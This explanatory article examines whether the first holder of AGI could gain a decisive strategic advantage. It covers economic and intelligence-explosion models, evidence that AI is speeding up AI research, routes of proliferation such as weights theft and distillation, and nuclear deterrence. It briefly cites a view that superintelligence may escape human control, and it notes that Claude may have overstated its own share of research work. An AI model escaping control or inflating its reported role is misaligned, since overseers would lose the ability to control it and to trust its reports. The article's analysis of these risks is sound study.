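# First-mover advantage from AGI and how its proliferation could be prevented

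## What do "first mover", "decisive advantage" and "proliferation" mean for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. Some writers on AI and security expect that the first actor to control it will gain a lead nobody else can close. Some also expect that if several actors had AGI, whichever attacked first would win. If they are right, it matters a great deal how many actors get AGI, and whether controlling chips, guarding models or making agreements between states can limit that number. Critics dispute nearly every part of this, including whether AGI would be safer in a few hands than in many.

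### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), published early that year, defines AGI as a system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks" and describes it as hypothetical. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, read this as an admission that the term had become marketing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

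The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had given a definition of AGI or a test for it. The society's own comparison shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires an AI to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that some Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that the term's meaning had drifted since the days when only technical papers used it.

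Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most of the dramatic claims about dominance concern superintelligence. AGI matters to these claims mainly because a leader who reaches it might then get far ahead through an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI.

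An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during its training. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model, for instance by removing its safeguards, and can run it with enough compute, the computing power used to train or operate AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A holder here is a state, company, group or person that controls a working AGI. A chatbot customer is not a holder, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut the customer off. Whether a company and its home government count as one holder or two depends on whether the government can command the company, which may be unclear until it tries. Proliferation is growth in the number of holders, whether by independent development, theft, copying, sale or open release.

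### Being first, staying ahead, dominating

People who talk about "winning the AI race" usually conflate three claims. The weakest is that reaching AGI before others brings gains, such as revenue, scientific results, or military tools that rivals lack. This is first-mover advantage, and it may be temporary. A stronger claim is that the gains last, because the lead reinforces itself and the follower cannot catch up by its own efforts. Analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, call such a lead a decisive economic advantage. The strongest claim is that the leader becomes able to dominate everyone else.

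The atomic bomb shows that a first mover can lack a decisive advantage even before proliferation begins. The United States had the bomb in 1945 and gained a good deal of influence from it, but it did not rule the world during its monopoly, which lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Dominating others is also harder than being stronger than them. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was the stronger side but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. His extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few dozen to few hundred inhabitants live with stone-age technology and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. These examples are better evidence of what a power can achieve with the sacrifices it will accept than of what it could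 do if it stopped caring about them. Mateusz also concedes that industrial countries have had little to gain from North Sentinel.

By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. It distinguishes two degrees of military lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most matters, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the worst actions. Only a "strategic monopoly" would amount to full domination, because the state could then disregard those weapons too and decide its rivals' fate.

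### Where "decisive strategic advantage" comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By his definition, a project has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds two qualifications. Whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the period, since one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from present and future attacks. An AI, or a state using one, could therefore cause a catastrophe without being able to rule the world.

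In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), participants considered an estimate that a team with a budget of one billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant thought the bar too high, because a project that can overpower the world's armies need not outproduce the world. A government that already commands a large part of the world economy would also need a far smaller multiple than a start-up.

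For about a decade, this remained a question for specialists. Mateusz says it entered policy debate in 2024, largely because of two essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". Neither used Bostrom's term, but Mateusz argues that both meant the same thing. A commission advising the US Congress on China then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Mateusz objects that such recommendations assume the United States can build a decisive AI soon enough to justify the investment, which doesn't follow from such an AI being possible in principle.

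An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it. Between 1945 and 1949, some people thought the United States should fully exploit its nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States instead offered in 1946 to place nuclear technology under an international agency, and the Soviet Union refused. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the monopoly had been decisive, since the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. A leader may hold back because it has moral objections, fears failure, or cannot tell how strong it is. Its rivals cannot rely on that restraint, and may react to what the leader could do long before it decides to act.

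### The argument, step by step

The case for limiting how many actors have AGI combines two lines of reasoning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' statements into camps. Experts in the "dominance" camp argue that automated AI research gives the leader a growing lead, which it can turn into new weapons and defences and then use to neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) starts from a future in which the leader does not do this and others catch up.

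1. A lead in AGI can become decisive. This is false if followers can copy the leader's advances about as fast as it makes them, or if nuclear weapons go on deterring it however good its AI becomes.
2. Among several holders, the first to attack tends to win. This depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier at a given level of technology. One of Herd's readers replied that biotechnology came closest to favouring attackers so heavily, and doubted that other fields did.
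3. More holders mean more chances that somebody attacks. Another reader argued the reverse, that a larger number strengthens deterrence because everyone else has reason to unite against an aggressor.
4. So the world should keep the number of holders small. Herd thinks people could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. Even someone who accepts the danger can reject the remedy, if the few holders would abuse their position or if money spent on defences would buy more safety.
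5. Governments and companies can in fact keep the number small. If they cannot, the earlier steps amount to a warning with no policy attached.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Suppose leads in AI never become decisive because everyone catches up within a year. A surprise attack among equals might still benefit the attacker, so the number of AGI holders would still be a concern. Or suppose a lead is decisive but defenders have the advantage among equals. Then it matters enormously who gets AGI first, but hardly at all how many others get it later.

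One of Herd's readers noticed some tension between the two halves of the argument. If striking first wins, the original leader could have struck before anyone caught up, and there would be no crowd of holders to fear. Such a strike would be a pivotal act, a drastic action by an early holder that stops others from building AGI. The reply in the discussion was that a pivotal act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so the people in charge may put it off until it would be even bloodier. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on the leader's hesitation, and so on politics as much as on technology. Within two days of posting, Herd also revised the summary to say that the first attacker "probably wins" rather than wins.

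All five steps assume that holders control their AGI. Amadori and colleagues describe a camp that rejects this assumption and expects superintelligence to escape human control, whoever builds it. These experts still think the number of builders matters, but because each one adds another chance of an accident. Another camp expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance between states, so in their view the five-step argument doesn't apply.

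### What can spread, and by which routes

Four things can pass from a leader to others: chips, weights, research methods and trained staff.

Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They worry about smuggling, in which a buyer in one country obtains chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them to another. Having chips does not by itself make anyone a holder of AGI, but chips supply the compute to train a model or to run one obtained elsewhere.

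For anyone with enough chips to run a model, the most direct way to become a holder is to get its weights. Weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them without removing the original. The thief might be an outside hacker, or an employee who wants money or believes everyone should have the technology. A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, but it cannot take the weights back from people who have downloaded them. Under staged access, the developer keeps the weights and lets vetted users use the model, either before everyone else or exclusively. Even then, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities without its weights by training a model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

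Research methods spread through papers, conversations and the people who know them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher at a US company who returns to a rival country for a visit, where officials press the researcher to disclose confidential research ideas before they can leave. A rival that learns a method still has to get chips and train a model, so this route is slower than stealing weights, but the rival can also use the method to build its next model.

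Staff know the methods and have the practical skill to apply them, and they can change employers or emigrate. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies. Expelling them to stop leaks would itself cause proliferation by sending much of that skill abroad. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies can be secured against the most capable states. Their nonproliferation plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and it relies on deterrence to manage the rivalry between great powers. Herd has the far more ambitious hope that the first holders of AGI will enforce a worldwide moratorium on its further development. "Preventing proliferation" covers both goals, and evidence that one is feasible may be only weak evidence about the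 other.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

The US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and the leading laboratories also have stronger ones that they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, so anyone with enough chips can run something close to what the leaders were offering earlier in the year. Depending on the definition of AGI, the world has either several holders of it or none. People who accept Brockman's description of Astra must also accept that its owner has not come to dominate anybody and that others are not far behind. The argument about decisive leads is therefore mostly about what AI will do next, above all whether it will speed up AI research enough to turn a gap of months into one that followers cannot close.

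## How could a short lead in AI become a lasting one?

Most technological leads fade as rivals copy, hire and invest. A lead in AI could last, because AI can do the research that produces better AI, and the income it earns can buy the chips to run more of it. Either process could widen a gap of months without further luck or skill on the leader's part, but whether that would happen depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

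### AI that improves AI

An intelligence explosion is the fastest way for a lead to grow. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the process into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

The gain can shrink at each step. A better model adds little labour if it can help with only a small part of the work. Extra labour adds little research effort if researchers are already waiting for compute to test their ideas. Extra effort also produces less progress as researchers use up the easier ideas.

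Much depends on the last of these. Suppose a doubling of AI capability also doubles research effort. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. The first might take 12 months, the next 9, then about 7, then 5, until compute or something else runs short. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though AI does a growing share of the research. Heavy use of AI in research is therefore weak evidence of an explosion.

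A rival can have an intelligence explosion too. If it follows the same path six months behind, the leader stays six months ahead, but the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable. The gap would shrink once the leader's progress levelled off and the rival passed through the same stages. To get a lasting advantage, the leader would have to stop others from following, or do something irreversible while the gap was widest, such as disarming its rivals.

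### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Many people who doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead expect AI to progress continuously across many companies and countries, which copy one another and can unite against a front-runner. Christiano described this as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this scenario but argued that it still left at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

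Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how long a lead would need to be. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and fighter aircraft stand no chance against designs thirty years newer. He borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player with 400 more points wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He reasoned that a thirty-year lead would therefore have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

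Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project could get far ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public innovations plus those it has kept to itself. The project with the most private innovations therefore has access to the most innovations overall, even though the others together discover far more.

A project hoarding its AI advances would have to withstand leaks, spying and the need to earn money. Kokotajlo did not expect these pressures to grow nearly as fast as technology, since people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. AI companies can also live on investors' money for years. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole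 economy was much more prone to leaks than one AI project.

In his illustrative scenario, the leading project is six months ahead, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at the speeds he had assumed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years of such progress, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he believed none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position.

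He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, yet the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects that hoard all their ideas behave the same way. If each doubles its stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 200 to the rival's 100, then a year later they have 400 and 200, so the gap in ideas has doubled while the leader is still one year ahead.

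Real projects also learn from everyone else, which is worse for the leader. Kokotajlo considered a front-runner that discovers 10% of its ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. In his example, public research speeds up both the front-runner and its rival, so the lead in time shrinks dramatically even though the lead in ideas grows slightly.

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the rival needs a year to find 100, so the leader is three years ahead. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival can find all 300 in under four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secrets to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a reader that his core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least if many projects shared in the progress.

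A decisive lead remains possible after this correction. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power could outpace other states and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Another reader suggested that spying and leaking might speed up less than technological progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but could not tell whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

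One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The answer probably depends on how quickly the leader can put its ideas to use. If the leader can use a new cyberweapon immediately, a rival four months behind has no defence against it yet. But a four-month lead helps little if the leader needs three years to build the factories and armies that its ideas make possible.

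### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also come to dominate through economic size alone. Davidson argued in 2025 that faster growth could by itself give one country dominance in practice, as the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma notes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026).

If a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AI lets its output rise by 20% a year relative to everyone else's, it would produce half the world's output after about six years and 90% after about eighteen. One reader of Kokotajlo's review proposed control of more than half of world output as an upper limit on what conquest requires, since a country that large could probably win by brute force.

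The weak point is the assumption that the difference in growth lasts. If all countries follow the same growth path, a fixed head start keeps the ratio between them constant when growth is steadily exponential, but widens it when growth keeps accelerating, as in an intelligence explosion. But six years, let alone eighteen, gives followers a long time to copy the leader's technology and build their own data centres. Sytsma uses a model to try to work out under what conditions they would catch up.

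### Sytsma's model

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in natural logarithms. A gap of zero means equality, a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital, such as buildings and machinery. Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy uses. The weight α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

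If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, and capital costs the same in both economies, Δκ rises to equal Δx + Δz and the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. If capital builds up slowly, an improvement in technology at first has only 70% of its eventual effect on income. This delay gives the follower more time but doesn't stop the technology gap from widening.

The technology gap changes each year by

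φ + λΔx + βΔz

The first term, φ, is a temporary head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months in the simulations and then fades. The last term represents learning by doing. An economy that uses more AI gathers more data and experience, which help it improve the technology. Only AI that the economy has the hardware to run counts towards this term.

The middle term, which contains the feedback rate λ, matters most. If λ is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the gap tends to close. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve even faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

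A starting gap of 0.25 means the leader's technology is about 28% better. If only the middle term acts on that gap, a feedback rate of −0.25 shrinks it to about 0.02 in ten years, leaving the leader only 2% ahead. A rate of +0.3 widens it to about 5 over the same period, making the leader's technology roughly 150 times better. At +0.1, the leader's technology is only about twice as good after ten years, so a lead can reinforce itself for a decade without giving anyone overwhelming superiority.

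A positive feedback rate is only one of three loops that can make a lead grow in the full model. The second is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. If ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment, and λ_z is the rate at which a deployment gap closes by itself, the flywheel runs away when

βρ > λλ_z

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps close fairly fast, at rates of −0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead keeps growing.

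The third loop runs through hardware. A richer economy can buy more chips and data centres, run more AI on them, learn from it, and become richer again. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, this loop runs away if

βμ > λ(λ_h + μ)

where μ measures how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware, and λ_h is the rate at which a hardware gap closes. Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003, roughly in line with recent spending on cloud infrastructure as a share of world output, to 0.1, which would resemble wartime mobilisation. A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead, because the follower cannot afford to buy its way out of the shortage.

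### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of capital, 20% to 24% of runs converged, while 39% to 62% reached a 100-fold gap in income. At that gap, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output.

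The remaining runs count as divergent, but the leader's income in them averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, which few people would call dominance. A longer head start hardly changed the share of runs that diverged, though it made extreme gaps more common. With fast-moving capital, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46% to 62%.

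These percentages can't be read as probabilities because they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. About 96% of the 100-fold outcomes contain an intelligence explosion, and most of those explosions follow from that choice. The simulations draw λ evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so about 62% of runs have a positive feedback rate from the start, which is enough in this model to make the gap diverge. All the converging runs must therefore come from the other 38%, and more than half of those converge.

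Of the 2,024 runs in which Sytsma found a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive feedback rate (λ), meaning they assumed an explosion, and 82 did not. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would be expected to have a positive rate, so roughly 78% of the runs with an assumed explosion ended in a 100-fold gap, against about 5% of the others. If Sytsma had drawn λ from −0.30 to +0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have assumed an explosion, and far fewer would have reached a 100-fold gap.

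The upper limit of +0.50 has no historical precedent, so Sytsma derived it from work by Daniel Eth and Davidson. They put the recent doubling time of AI software progress at about six months, equal to 1.4 log points a year, and thought that automated research could plausibly make this progress 3 to 6 times faster. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress stays beyond the follower's reach. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. Some evidence supports the figure of a half, but the quarter is a guess, and it matters a great deal because the main disagreement is over how much of the leader's progress the follower can copy.

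The derived number also fits the equation poorly. It measures how many log points the gap would widen each year, whatever its present size, but the model uses it as λ, which multiplies the existing gap. A gap of 0.25 then widens by only 0.125 in a year, while a gap of 5 widens by 2.5. At the top of the range, the simulations therefore probably understate how fast a small lead would grow and greatly overstate how fast a large one would. Sytsma acknowledges that catching up might get easier as the gap widens, in which case the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

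The model's main lesson is still that a lead can become self-reinforcing without an explosion, although this rarely happened in the simulations. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owners' control, and leaves out political responses such as alliances.

### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then tested what would happen if the follower intervened once the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for it to turn income into more hardware. American chip controls on China work the other way, with the leader restricting the follower.

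| Strength of denial | Explosion runs: 100-fold gap averted | Explosion runs: average delay if not averted | Other runs: 100-fold gap averted | Other runs: average delay if not averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |

Denial does badly against an explosion partly because Sytsma gave it a small effect. Even the strong version lowers the feedback rate by only 0.06, which turns a rate of +0.3 into +0.24, so the gap keeps widening a little more slowly. A policy that cut the rate much further would do better, if any follower could carry one out. The 92.8% success rate in the other cases is more encouraging, but it comes from only about eighty runs.

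A milder policy, in which the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets, did much worse. Even its strong version prevented the 100-fold gap in only 19% of non-explosion cases and fewer than 1% of explosion cases.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is a fair reading of the explosion cases, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough. It is less convincing for the other cases, where tripling the strength of denial without changing its timing raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. Sytsma did not test theft of the leader's models, which could shrink the technology gap immediately instead of slowing its growth.

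### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Because so much depends on the feedback rate, it matters whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original results showed leading models' time horizons doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

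If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a developer with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. This ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If the doubling time halved, the same six-month lead would let the developer's models handle tasks eight times as long.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would probably shift the leader's and the rival's in the same direction, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either horizon alone.

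AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as good at research. AI companies have improved their models fastest on work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Choosing a promising line of research takes similar judgement, and an intelligence explosion would need either AI that could do this well or people who could keep up with the rest of AI's output.

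METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen employee interviews and studied internal data. They estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

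When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using its secrets to speed up their own work. This is the hoarding of ideas Kokotajlo described, and it suggests that Anthropic believes it knows things its rivals do not.

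Better training methods could also explain faster progress. They don't require AI to do any of the research, and other companies can adopt them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

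Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
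2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the present figure must be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if such gains compounded, a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

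Yet her calculation also gives a reason to doubt that they will compound so quickly. On her figures, a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles the pace, and the company needs ever more labour just to maintain that pace.

Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks the findings refute the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since progress has accelerated although the growth of compute has not. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress 2 to 3 times faster.

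Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. As the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then examined how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The study found no area in which Claude worked entirely by itself. The growth is striking even if Claude overstated its own role, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster research progressed as a result.

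A company could have AI write most of its code and still see no speed-up if its people remained the bottleneck or AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Even a large speed-up creates a lasting lead only if rivals don't get it too. Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast. If that estimate replaces the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's calculation and the other assumptions stay the same, the technology gap widens by about 0.17 to 0.35 log points a year. If rivals never automated their own research, the leader's relative advantage would grow 6- to 32-fold in ten years. If rivals automated theirs one year after the leader and gained as much from it, the advantage would grow by only 20% to 40% and then stop growing.

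## Could a lead in AI defeat another great power?

A state with better AI could dominate another great power only if it turned that AI into weapons, or into a threat the other government believed, before that government could respond. Nuclear weapons make this much harder, because a state that is behind in everything else can still use them to destroy its opponent's cities.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a short lead

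Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, makes the best-known case that a short lead in AI would be enough to defeat another great power. His precedent is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth.

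Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, a lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner also thinks that "mere months" could be decisive, for the separate reason that a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. The country with the better AI might then shut down a rival's forces by hacking, even before building many new weapons.

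The Gulf War shows that superior equipment can beat numbers, but it is a poor guide to war between great powers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition arrived with equipment that its members had spent decades developing, buying and learning to use, whereas a leader in AI would start with designs. The coalition also stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

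### Rivals adapt

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that people easily overstate what the first country with a military AGI would gain. One reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin, even a perfect intelligence will guess wrong half the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and could have ended in disaster if they had realised sooner. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best available, but the plan would still have been risky.

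Weisiger's other reason is that modern firepower destroys equipment very quickly. Someone would have to build factories for the billions of drones Aschenbrenner imagines, supply those factories with parts, and keep replacing the drones the enemy shoots down. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger therefore expects the supply of new equipment to limit what an AGI could achieve on the battlefield.

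This argument is more convincing about better planning than about better weapons. Unpredictability would not have saved Iraqi tank crews from opponents who could see farther in the dark. Weisiger accepts that armies unprepared for modern war would fall even further behind, but expects a much smaller gap between an army with AGI and an advanced army without it. That is plausible if the army without AGI is a year or two behind, but much less plausible if it is effectively thirty years behind.

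*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also emphasizes the size of the lead. In its hypothetical example, AI at capability level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, no single breakthrough would win the race, and the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there.

They also draw on 2023 work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses throughout an economy. Spreading such technologies through industry and the armed forces has mattered more than inventing them, and has usually taken decades. Ding and Dafoe therefore think a country is unlikely to be able to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. AI might spread faster than electricity did, because it can help redesign factories and train staff. But if military strength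 depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, a country with slightly worse AI and many more factories might be stronger.

### The nuclear obstacle

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's population. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons removed this requirement and much of the advantage of being stronger. He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

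Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet can hardly force it to do anything on the issues it cares about most. The 100-fold gaps in Sytsma's simulations would therefore not be enough to subdue a nuclear-armed follower.

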